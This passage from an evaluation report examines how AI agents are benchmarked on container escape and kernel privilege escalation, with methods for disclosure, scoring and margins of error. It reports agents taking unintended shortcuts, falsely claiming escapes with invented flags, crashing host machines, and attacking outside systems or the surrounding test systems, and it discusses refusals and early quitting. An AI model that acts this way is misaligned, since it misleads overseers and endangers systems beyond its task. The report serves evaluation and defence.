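|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13 | 16 |
| Plain, with coaching | 22 | 8 |
| Codex | 20 | not tested |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead in the plain scaffold and far behind in the coached one. Some of its decline is technical, because failed connections to the model were about three times as common in the coached runs and ended many of them early. Still, a tester who used only the coached scaffold would have ranked the two models in the opposite order.

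GPT-5.5 did about as well in Codex as it did with coaching, and each run cost around $10 instead of $67. In Codex it also ran code of its own choice on one flaw, which it had never done in the plain scaffold. Lee and Brumley consider this a small effect because Mythos Preview did the same on 18 flaws without any special tool. They are probably right about the final step, but the scaffold made a considerable difference in the middle of the scale, where GPT-5.5's count rose from 13 to 20 or more.

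The scaffold also determines whether an agent can use a large token budget. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attempt soon exceeds that amount. McFadyen and colleagues had the model replace the older part of its record with a summary once the record passed 130,000 tokens. A tester who raises the budget without such a feature may see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the model has reached the limit of its ability. AISI used a similar feature in its long runs and says it can't tell exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

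### Lost ability or unwillingness?

GPT-5.2 scored 0.27 on SandboxEscapeBench, lower than the older GPT-5's 0.50. The 95% confidence intervals (0.19 to 0.37 and 0.40 to 0.60) don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened the newer model's skills as an agent, though they have no access to the training details.

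The transcripts suggest another explanation. In 92.3% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before it ran out of tokens. It regularly gave up after 20 to 30 tool calls, saying the escape was impossible or beyond its abilities, whereas GPT-5 tended to keep trying. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the outset. About 46% of its runs contained refusal language, usually partway through and often as a demand for proof of authorisation.

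The 92.3% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 13 failures, 12 of which count toward it. The team had another model judge one transcript per task. The true share could be as low as two thirds, which would still be high.

Early stopping could explain the whole gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5, but this is far from certain. In 90 runs, GPT-5.2 succeeded about 24 times and GPT-5 about 45 times. Of GPT-5.2's roughly 66 failures, 25 were on level 4 and 5 tasks, which none of the original nine models solved. To match GPT-5, GPT-5.2 would have had to succeed in about half of the other 41 or so. This is possible, given that GPT-5 succeeded in about two thirds of its runs on the tasks below level 4.

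Giving up is also different from refusing. Every SandboxEscapeBench task has a working solution, so a model that calls a task impossible is wrong, and misjudging when to give up is a real weakness in an agent. Some of these statements may have been reworded refusals, but this can't be determined from the transcripts. The score of 0.27 is best read as an accurate description of what GPT-5.2 did in this test and probably an underestimate of what it could do. It does not show that the newer model lost ability.

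Leaving out the abandoned runs would not correct the score, because a model probably abandons the hardest tasks most often. A better check would use harmless tasks that need similar skills and persistence, such as repairing a badly configured server. If GPT-5.2 did as well as GPT-5 on those, unwillingness would become the more likely explanation for its lower score.

Counting refusals alone can also mislead. GPT-5.5 used refusal language in 35.6% of its runs, but mostly after it had broken its sandbox and could no longer succeed. Other models refused in one message, then went on to complete the task.

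Early stopping is harder to interpret in ExploitGym because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after deciding that a flaw was unusable, and in some cases they may have been right. Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. But Wang and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 at a lower reasoning setting than Opus 4.6 because they had often seen it stop early, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

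Outright refusals were less common there. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the 898 tasks (about 4%) and GLM-5.1 refused 23 (about 3%). The main runs took place under trusted access programmes, which removed the filters but not the refusal training.

### The same model with its filters on

Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with default instructions and OpenAI's default filters on. The filters blocked 88.2% of the attempts before the agent used any tools. In the rest, the agent averaged 4.4 successful requests to the model and never got beyond examining the target. No attempt produced an exploit, although the model had the second-highest score in the benchmark with the filters off.

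Readers need both the filtered and unfiltered results to see that GPT-5.5 can write exploits but that not every customer can use it to do so. The filtered result shows how the product responded to a plain request at the time of the test. It does not measure how well the filters would hold against someone determined to get past them, and OpenAI can change the filters at any time without changing the model.

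Testers should measure ability and deployed behaviour separately. To measure ability, they should test a version with as few safeguards as the developer will provide, a large budget and a good scaffold. The result indicates what the agent could do if the safeguards failed. To measure deployed behaviour, they should test the product exactly as customers get it, and repeat the test whenever the safeguards change.

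### What a test report should disclose

AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a cramped test. McFadyen and colleagues add that evaluators should report success across a range of budgets and state every choice about how the agent may work. For tests of privilege escalation and container escape, a client should ask for:

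- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, the reasoning setting and the safeguards that were active;
- the scaffold and its version, the tools it offered, any coaching, and how it handled records too long for the model to keep in view;
- the full instructions, including anything that only some models received, and everything the agent learned about the flaw in advance;
- the limits on tokens, time, turns and cost, with a curve of success against budget and a note on whether it was still rising at the end;
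- the number of attempts per task, whether the agent could reset the target, and what feedback it received on its submissions;
- a count of how the failed runs ended, with separate figures for reaching a limit, refusing, giving up, hitting a filter, breaking the sandbox and technical errors.

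## Deciding what counts as success and how sure the number is

A captured flag proves the agent got past the barrier, provided it could not have guessed the flag or obtained it beforehand. ExploitGym generates its flags dynamically, so a model can't have memorised them. Marchand and colleagues print a flag from SandboxEscapeBench in one of their sample transcripts, so anyone who reuses that benchmark should replace the flags in case a newer model was trained on the paper.

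The flag does not show which route the agent took. Most of these tests plant or assign a particular weakness, and an agent can reach root through a different one without showing that it can exploit the intended weakness.

### Any breach, or the assigned one

In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues count both captured flags and successes. An agent captures a flag by submitting the right string, but it succeeds only if it also used the flaw it was given.

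| Model | Flags captured | Through the assigned flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 8% on flags and 31% on assigned flaws, so the apparent gap between the two models depends on which is counted.

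Wang and colleagues read some of the transcripts from the other cases. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one while studying it, and switched. More rarely, it decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched the rest of the program, in a few cases by fuzzing (feeding the program many generated inputs to see what breaks).

A company that relies on a barrier should look at the flag count, because an intruder who gets root by an unexpected route still has root. The stricter count is better for judging how dangerous a particular flaw is, such as when deciding which fix to install first. It is also fairer for comparing models' skill at building exploits, because when a target has several flaws, one agent may find an easy way in that another never looks for.

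Neither count measures the ability to find zero-days. The 69 other breaches by Mythos Preview and the 90 by GPT-5.5 may not have relied on new flaws, because the targets run old software and, as Wang and colleagues point out, agents may already know about other flaws in those versions. A tester who wanted to claim new discoveries would have to check each flaw against the published records. The flag counts also combine all three kinds of target, so they don't show how many of the other breaches were in the kernel.

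OpenAI had the same problem in its project to find and exploit unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. In an early run, its agents claimed 200 root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different zero-day from the assigned one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*. Those 20 exploits did give root, but a maintainer who applied a fix for the assigned flaw would have left open the flaw the exploit used. OpenAI then tightened the task rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

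### Using agents as judges

Finding out which flaw an exploit used requires reading a long transcript and often the exploit's code. The seven models in ExploitGym captured 575 flags in total, so Wang and colleagues gave the job to two agents, GPT-5.5 running in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code. Each agent received the transcript, the exploit files, the description of the flaw and the input that triggers it.

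To check the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 runs that had captured a flag, settled their disagreements, and dropped one run that both had marked as unsure. Of the remaining 58 runs, 30 had used the assigned flaw and 28 had not. The GPT-5.5 judge matched the human label on all 58. The Claude judge matched it on 56, and in the other two it wrongly counted exploits for an unrelated flaw as uses of the assigned one.

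This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even a perfect record on 58 runs is compatible with an error rate of about 6%. The Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits it should have rejected, or 7%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 23%.

Both judges scored every flag captured by five of the models. They agreed on 294 of the 313 flags, and people decided the other 19. Only the Claude judge scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic carried out. If that judge wrongly accepted 7% of the unrelated exploits, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes are mistakes. At 23%, about 20 would be mistakes, and Mythos Preview would still be ahead of GPT-5.5. So the ranking is fairly safe, unless the judge does much worse on Mythos Preview's transcripts than on the sample.

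A model used as a judge may also refuse to classify some transcripts. Marchand and colleagues used a Claude model to scan the SandboxEscapeBench transcripts, and it declined to classify some of them, mostly on tasks whose exploits it treated as harmful. The missing verdicts are therefore concentrated on some of the most dangerous tasks. A client should ask how many transcripts the judge left unclassified and whether a person read them.

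### Shortcuts that end in a real flag

In SandboxEscapeBench, a run succeeds if the agent submits exactly the right flag. Marchand and colleagues argue that this all-or-nothing rule prevents agents from gaming the score, but it stops them only from passing with an invented flag, not from reaching the real flag by an unintended route. Models found four such routes during development, and the score alone would have shown all four as ordinary successes.

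The transcripts showed agents using default logins or an easier kernel flaw instead of the planted weakness. In one of the kernel cases, Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning shows that it identified the kernel version, checked whether another published flaw applied, and chose that one, although a ready-made exploit for the intended flaw was in a folder it could open. The intended flaw was rated level 5 and the one it used level 3, so a tester who saw only the flag would have overrated the model.

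Marchand and colleagues write that none of the original nine models succeeded at levels 4 and 5, but their full table lists two successes in five runs for Opus 4.5 on this task. The most likely explanation is that those two runs used the unintended shortcut.

There is a similar doubt about Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 13 of its 15 runs at level 5. The team reports a scan for alternative solutions only for the original nine models, so some of the newer model's successes may have used an easier weakness than the planted one. This matters little for whether the model can get out of an outdated container, but a lot for the claim that it can carry out a level 5 exploit.

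### Agents that wrongly claim success

Some agents report an escape that never happened. Marchand and colleagues examined one transcript for each combination of model and task, and calculated how often each model claimed success in runs it had failed.

| Model | False claims, as a share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 20.0% |
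| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini | 0% |

Each of these percentages comes from a small number of runs. DeepSeek-R1's figure is probably 13 out of 15. Opus 4.5 failed only about eight to ten of the sampled runs, so its true rate could be nearly 30% even though the measured rate is 0%. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is still far too large to be luck.

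DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run, and 94 in one run. In one transcript, it described a plausible series of steps, claimed to have read the protected file, and submitted a flag it had made up. Someone who read only the final message could easily have believed it. But many wrong submissions don't always mean dishonest or confused reporting, because several GPT models used the submission tool to say that the task was impossible or that they would not continue.

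Requiring an exact match with a secret flag catches every false claim, and if the flag is hard to guess, testers can safely let the agent submit as often as it likes. A test on a company's own software may have no flag unless the testers add one. They should not accept the agent's account of what it did. They can place a random string on the host just before the run, or have someone else repeat the exploit on a fresh copy of the system.

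### Crashes

Many failures in the long runs of SandboxEscapeBench ended with a broken sandbox. This happened in all 14 of Claude Mythos Preview's failures, 15 of GPT-5.5's 32, 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31 and 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30. Marchand and colleagues identified these runs by looking for a final series of commands that all failed with the same error code and checking the output for typical signs of a dead system. Many crashes came early, including half of GPT-5.5's, which occurred in the first 5% of the run. After that, the agent could do nothing useful with the rest of its budget.

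The team counts a crash as a failure. This is right for an attacker who has one chance at a live system, but it underestimates what an attacker could do after rehearsing on a copy of the target.

For a company worried about its own agents, a crash can itself be an incident. The scan found 75 crashes among the newer models. Eighteen of them disabled the whole virtual machine, which would have taken down every other container on a shared host. The agent didn't get the flag in those cases, but the container did not protect the machine either. The other 57 crashes mostly damaged the container or the software that runs it.

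When some runs crash, it is better to give the success rate as a range than to leave those runs out. Mythos Preview's success rate is 84% if every crash counts as a failure, and 100% if every crashed run would otherwise have succeeded. For GPT-5.5, the range is 64% to 81%. If the crashed runs were left out, Mythos Preview would have 76 successes in 76 runs, and any model could improve its score by crashing on the tasks it can't solve. Testers who need a narrower range can rerun the crashed attempts on a machine that the agent is allowed to reset.

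### The margin of error on a score

GPT-5 completed 89 of its 90 planned runs on SandboxEscapeBench and succeeded in 44 of them, or 49%. If the team repeated the test, the number would probably change a little, because there is some randomness in what a model writes and therefore in what the agent tries. A confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with the result. Marchand and colleagues use the 95% Wilson interval, which behaves well in small samples and for scores close to 0% or 100%. For k successes in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

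(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 44 successes in 89 runs, the interval for the success rate is 39% to 60%. A newer model that scored 55% on the same number of runs could easily be no better.

The interval is most useful when an agent never succeeds. GPT-5 failed all 25 of its runs on the five tasks at levels 4 and 5. With zero successes, the upper end of the interval is z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84/28.84, or about 13%. A model with a true success rate of 13% would still fail 25 times in a row about 3% of the time, so we can't confidently rule that rate out. The 13% is also an average over five tasks, and for any one task, five failures in five runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 43%.

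A 13% success rate matters if the attacker can try again. At that rate, twenty independent attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time, and Marchand and colleagues note that many of their original runs cost about a dollar. Testers would need 73 runs without a success to bring the upper end of the interval down to 5%, and about 380 to bring it down to 1%. A claim that a model "cannot" do something is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many times it tried.

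Intervals are less useful for comparing two models on the same tasks. In ExploitGym, where each agent had one attempt per task, Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks, which gives an interval of 15% to 20%, and GPT-5.5 solved 120, which gives 11% to 16%. The intervals overlap slightly, but comparing the results task by task gives stronger evidence of a difference. The 91 tasks that both models solved don't help show which is better. Of the 95 tasks that only one model solved, Mythos Preview solved 66 and GPT-5.5 solved 29. If the models were equally good, each of these 95 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand times.

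On the kernel tasks, GPT-5.5 leads 22 to 12, out of 193. The intervals overlap here too, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many kernel tasks both models solved, so it is hard to tell whether the lead is real. A client who wants to compare models on privilege escalation should ask for task-by-task results.

### Eighteen tasks are not ninety

In SandboxEscapeBench, each model's 90 planned runs consist of five attempts at each of 18 tasks. An agent tends to get the same result each time it tries a task. GPT-5 solved eight of the tasks in all five runs and another in four of the five, and it never solved the other nine. After the first attempt at a task, the other four added very little information about how it would do on a new one.

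Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ measures how similar the results on the same task are, from 0 (no more alike than results on different tasks) to 1 (always the same). In the full results, ρ is about 0.96 for GPT-5, so its 89 runs give only as much information as 18 or 19 independent runs. Mythos Preview was less consistent, with a ρ of about 0.34, so its 90 runs are equivalent to about 38 independent ones.

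The right margin of error therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is that GPT-5 would score about 50% again on these 18 tasks, the interval of 0.39 to 0.60 is, if anything, too wide. If the claim is about container weaknesses in general, it is more honest to report that GPT-5 solved 9 of 18 tasks, which gives an interval of 0.29 to 0.71. Even this wider interval is optimistic, because the formula assumes a random sample of weaknesses. Marchand and colleagues chose their tasks to cover different kinds of exploit and because working exploits were available, and no formula can correct for that selection.

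A client with a fixed budget who wants results that generalise beyond the tested tasks should usually pay for more tasks rather than more attempts at each one. Extra attempts are worth the money when the client wants to know how reliably an agent can exploit one particular weakness, such as one in the client's own container.

### Once in five, or every time

Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of its runs and solved every task at least once in five attempts, which gives it a pass@5 of 100%. These two measures are easy to confuse. Marchand and colleagues compare the 100% with 56% for Claude Opus 4.5, which they describe as a share of "samples", meaning runs, but the 56% matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 out of 18). Opus 4.5's success rate per run is 49% in the main text and 52% in the full table, which leaves out six runs, probably because technical errors cut them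 short. Comparing the 49% with Mythos Preview's 100% would exaggerate the progress between the two models.

The next table adds a stricter measure, the share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts. GPT-5 had a much smaller token budget than the other three models.

| Model | Tasks solved every time | Success per run | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 49% | 50% |
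| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 64% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 66% | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 67% | 84% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 reliably solved no more tasks than GPT-5, but it solved many more at least once. It trails Opus 4.6 in the first two columns and leads it by one task in the last.

If a model has a chance p of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time has a 67% chance of counting as solved after five attempts. Mythos Preview solved one of its tasks only once in five attempts and another only twice. If the observed rates were the true ones, a second set of five attempts per task would solve all 18 tasks only about 60% of the time, so a score of 94% (17 of 18) on a repeat would not suggest that the model had got worse.

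Success in at least one run is the right measure for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, while success per run better fits an attacker with a single chance. Success in at least one run rises with the number of attempts, so scores from tests that allow one, three and five tries are not comparable. A client can avoid this problem by asking for the number of successes and attempts on each task, which are enough to calculate all three measures.

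## What agents achieve on known weaknesses

By the end of 2025, the strongest models could escape a badly configured container almost every time but could exploit very few of the published flaws in container software and the Linux kernel. Models released in 2026 exploit many of those flaws. The main evidence on containers comes from SandboxEscapeBench, whose results are independent of the models' developers.

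### Container escape with 2.5 million tokens

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models. The table shows the percentage of completed attempts that succeeded. At levels 4 and 5, only Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, and its two successes probably came from a shortcut.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 41 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 41 | 49 |
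| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 17 | 40 |
| GPT-5-mini | 93 | 53 | 3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 73 | 0 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 40 | 0 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 13 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47 | 47 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-5-nano | 20 | 40 | 0 | 10 |

The paper's main text gives both leading models 0.40 at level 3, apparently because it counts unfinished attempts as failures. Each model succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts at the same three of the seven tasks and never solved the other four, so neither number means that it had a 40% chance on every level 3 task.

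The type of weakness explains the results better than the level does. On the eight tasks with a misconfiguration, GPT-5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. On the ten tasks with a published software flaw, it succeeded in 5 of 49, all on a single kernel flaw that lets a program overwrite files it only has permission to read. Opus 4.5 succeeded in all 38 of its completed attempts at misconfigurations and in 6 of 46 at published flaws. Four of those six were on the same kernel flaw, and the other two were the probable shortcuts. The other seven models exploited no published flaws in about 340 attempts.

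Some misconfigurations let almost any model escape the container. When the container had control over Docker on the host, the nine models escaped in 43 of 45 attempts. The two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, escaped every time. Smaller models were less consistent on other misconfigurations. Claude Haiku 4.5 always escaped from a container with nearly all of root's powers but never from one that could edit the host's settings, although the expert rated both tasks level 1.

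Harder misconfigurations take some persistence. In one level 3 run, Opus 4.5 checked for several common mistakes without success, then realised that the container had a privilege that let it read files regardless of their permissions. Its first program to use this privilege failed, but it corrected the program and got the flag after 47 tool calls. The better models could do this in 2025, but most successful runs were much shorter, at fewer than 25 messages.

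### The same tasks with up to 100 million tokens

Marchand and colleagues later tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. They mention five new models but give scores for four. The next table compares those four models with the two highest-scoring models from the first round, again as percentages of completed attempts.

| Model | Token limit | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Misconfigurations | Published flaws |
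|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 41 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 41 | 0 | 14 | 100 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 69 | 0 | 33 | 100 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 71 | 0 | 47 | 100 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 66 | 0 | 47 | 90 | 44 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 86 | 30 | 87 | 98 | 74 |

The leading models had little room to improve at exploiting misconfigurations, so almost all the progress has been in exploiting published flaws. A company that relied on careful configuration and was slow to install fixes had a fairly good chance of withstanding the models of 2025, but it would have a poor chance against Mythos Preview, at least if nobody was monitoring the container.

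Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. It was the only model to solve the task built around the Dirty COW kernel flaw, succeeding in three of five attempts. Opus 4.5 failed that task all five times, although it used the same flaw as a shortcut in another task, where the container also had a broad privilege that helped the model complete the escape. Exploiting a kernel flaw may therefore be only part of an escape, and whether the agent gets further can depend on the container's other settings.

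Mythos Preview was also the only model to solve either of the level 4 tasks, with three successes in ten attempts. Both tasks involve orchestration software. One relies on a flaw in a tool that copies files out of containers, and the other on a networking flaw that exposes services that only the host should be able to reach.

Oddly, level 5 was easier for the newer models, largely because of a single task with an old kernel flaw, which accounts for 19 of their 32 successes at that level. When Opus 4.5 took its shortcut in this task, it had access to a ready-made exploit for the intended flaw. If that exploit was still available in the later runs, success shows that an agent could find and use an exploit, but not that it could write one. Mythos Preview's lead on difficult flaws is larger than the level 5 column suggests, because it succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts on the other two level 5 tasks,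 while the other three newer models succeeded in 5 of 30 between them.

### How much of the gain came from the budget

The token budget grew from 2.5 million to 100 million, a little more than five doublings, so some of the improvement must come from that increase.

The results for Opus 4.6 allow a rough estimate of how much the larger token budget matters. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 66% of attempts with the larger budget, compared with 52% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, with the smaller one. This 14-point difference includes both the effect of the extra tokens and any improvement in the model. If Opus 4.6 is at least as good as Opus 4.5 at the same budget, Opus 4.5 would have scored no more than about 66% with 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview scored 84%, so it would still lead Opus 4.5 by at least 18 points at equal budgets.

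The estimate depends on the newer Opus model being no worse than the older one, which is likely but not certain, since some newer models have scored lower than their predecessors in these tests. Marchand and colleagues plot both groups of models on the same chart of success against tokens, so readers can compare them by eye at 2.5 million tokens. A table of the newer models' scores at that budget would be much more useful, and anyone who commissions a similar test should ask for one.

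Marchand and colleagues also argue that models mastered this benchmark unusually quickly. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, solved 56% of the tasks at least once, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. On Cybench, by comparison, scores took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10% to 82%. The SandboxEscapeBench comparison starts from a much higher score and includes the larger budget, which weakens the contrast. Models did improve rapidly on published flaws, but these dates are a poor basis for estimating how rapidly.

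### Kernel exploits in ExploitGym

SandboxEscapeBench has a few kernel flaws, whereas ExploitGym has 193. The table shows how many tasks each model solved through the assigned flaw, in one attempt of up to two hours with mitigations off. The last column shows how many of its kernel successes each model repeated with mitigations on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520 tasks) | V8 (185 tasks) | Kernel (193 tasks) | Kernel, repeated with mitigations on |
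|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | – |

These results are less independent than those from SandboxEscapeBench, because Anthropic carried out the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

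Wang and colleagues regard success on the kernel tasks as an especially important sign of advanced ability, and give four reasons why the kernel is harder to exploit than other software:

- An exploit for a memory flaw often depends on what is stored next to what. All programs on a machine share the kernel's memory pool, so unrelated activity keeps changing its layout.
- Many kernel flaws appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way, and the attacker can't fully control the timing.
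- Kernels differ in version and configuration, so an exploit may have to be adapted to each one.
- Observing the inside of a running kernel requires a special setup, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

These are plausible reasons, but the team did not test them separately, for example by giving agents better debugging tools. Also, only one of the two leaders did much worse on kernel tasks. Mythos Preview solved 21% of the tasks with ordinary programs and 6% of the kernel tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 14% and 11%.

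Even these percentages are hard to compare, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Separate kernel results for the kernelCTF and syzbot flaws would help, but Wang and colleagues don't provide them. They do report that in V8, agents had more success with flaws reported by people than with flaws found by automated searches. This is probably because people tend to report flaws with a clear impact, and the same may be true of the kernel.

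Most of the money in such a test goes to failed attempts. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $35 per task on average across the whole benchmark, or about $31,000 in total and $260 per success. Wang and colleagues don't give a separate cost for the kernel tasks.

Together, the seven models solved 190 of the 898 tasks within two hours. Adding runs of up to six hours by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised the total to 239. An attacker with access to several models and more time could therefore exploit more of these flaws than any one score indicates.

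### What happened when the mitigations were on

The kernel tasks have two optional mitigations. One loads the kernel at a random position in memory each time the machine starts, so an exploit can't rely on fixed addresses. The other stops ordinary users from creating user namespaces, which are private environments where they hold some of root's powers. A program inside a user namespace can reach parts of the kernel that are normally closed to it, so this restriction may put some flaws out of any agent's reach.

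With standard mitigations on, GPT-5.5 repeated 8 of its 22 successful kernel exploits and Mythos Preview repeated 3 of its 12. In some cases, agents got around memory address randomization by using information that the system leaks indirectly.

With mitigations on, Wang and colleagues reran only the tasks that a model had already solved, so GPT-5.5 never attempted the other 171 of the 193. It might have solved a few of them, since it had only one attempt at each the first time and some failures were probably bad luck. Its score on all 193 tasks with mitigations on could therefore have been higher than 8.

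On the other hand, the fall from 22 to 8 probably exaggerates the effect of the mitigations, because some of the original successes were lucky and the model would have failed to repeat them even with nothing changed. On SandboxEscapeBench, when GPT-5.5 succeeded once with a published flaw, it succeeded in about 82% of its other attempts at the same flaw. If roughly the same rate applied to the kernel tasks, it would have repeated about 18 of its 22 successes with mitigations still off, so the mitigations would account for about 10 of the 14 failures. The repeat rate may well be lower on ExploitGym, where the agent has to write the exploit. To measure the effect, a tester would have to rerun the same tasks with mitigations off as a control, and ideally run the full set with them on.

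Mitigations can also change which model looks most dangerous. With them on, Mythos Preview repeated 17 of its 38 successes in V8, while GPT-5.5 repeated 3 of 27 and GPT-5.4 none of 15. One of the successes GPT-5.4 lost was an impressive exploit that still depended on weak defences. The agent started from an input that crashed only a special developer build and caused a harmless error in the normal version. It worked out how to use the underlying flaw to take full control of the program, but could not do so once the defences were back on.

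Wang and colleagues report that, with mitigations on, the seven models together succeeded on 37 tasks with ordinary programs, 20 with V8 and 12 with the kernel. These totals equal the sums of the individual models' results, so a flaw that two models exploited probably counts twice. The models may therefore have exploited fewer than 12 different kernel flaws despite the mitigations.

### Later models

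OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test, Astra did better on ExploitGym than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used fewer tokens. The card gives success rates only in a chart, with no separate figure for the kernel, so it doesn't show whether Astra has improved on GPT-5.5's 22 kernel exploits.

Even with a kernel figure, a direct comparison would be unreliable. OpenAI used a revised version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks, 186 of them in the kernel. It kept the test environment offline, which could lower a score. It also limited tokens instead of time, and the lack of a time limit could raise a score. A fair comparison would require rerunning GPT-5.5 under the new conditions.

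OpenAI had good reason to take the environment offline, since its agents had attacked another company's systems during an ExploitGym run in July. That incident also means a high score could reflect attempts to cheat rather than exploits against the target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulated test built from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, in which an agent could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, and it solved some of the tasks legitimately. This is some evidence that Astra earned its ExploitGym score legitimately, though it again comes from the developer. The revised benchmark also keeps the judge's check on the assigned flaw, which should exclude a flag stolen from the testing system.

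OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at its lowest reasoning setting. This means Astra ran code of its choice in V8 for each of the 41 flaws in at least one of five attempts. In Lee and Brumley's earlier tests, Mythos Preview did this for 18 of them.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of that score may come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that one to run its code. That success doesn't show that Astra could build an exploit for the assigned flaw.

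To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ends. Astra ran code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and with far fewer tokens. This is better evidence of skill than the 100% result, because Astra can't have memorised exploits for these flaws. However, Astra also used two zero-days, so the results don't measure only its work on known flaws. OpenAI notes that they reflect the access it gives to vetted defenders, so an ordinary customer would probably not get the same help.

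Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, a vendor's blog post, repeats ExploitBench scores from an OpenAI table. The table lists 78% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest gap, 4.5 points, is equivalent to full credit on only about two flaws. OpenAI later adjusted the scoring, which raises results slightly, so Astra's lead over all three is probably a little smaller than it appears. None of these scores involves a kernel or a container.

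Some independent evidence comes from the security company Irregular, which tested Astra before its release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of tests. The closest to the benchmarks in this section are the Atomic Challenges, which are narrowly defined tasks in attacking networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and avoiding detection. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once, and its average success rate was 100% on the vulnerability tasks but only 52% on avoiding detection. These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra is very good at exploitation, but they provide little evidence about privilege escalation or container escape because they don't report them separately.

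Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B each escaped 14 times on SandboxEscapeBench, always through a misconfiguration. GLM-5.1 solved four ExploitGym tasks, none of them in the kernel. But DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B date from 2025 and had the smaller token budget, and newer open-weight models may do considerably better. A company that wants to know what an attacker could do with an open-weight model should test a current one with a large token budget, on published flaws as well as misconfigurations.

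## Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in security research

The benchmarks test agents on known weaknesses. Security teams also run agents on current versions of widely used software, where the agent must find a flaw before it can exploit it. The largest published result of this kind for privilege escalation is OpenAI's Linux kernel project of October 2026, in which agents built root exploits for 948 flaws in a single run.

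### How agents and people divide the work

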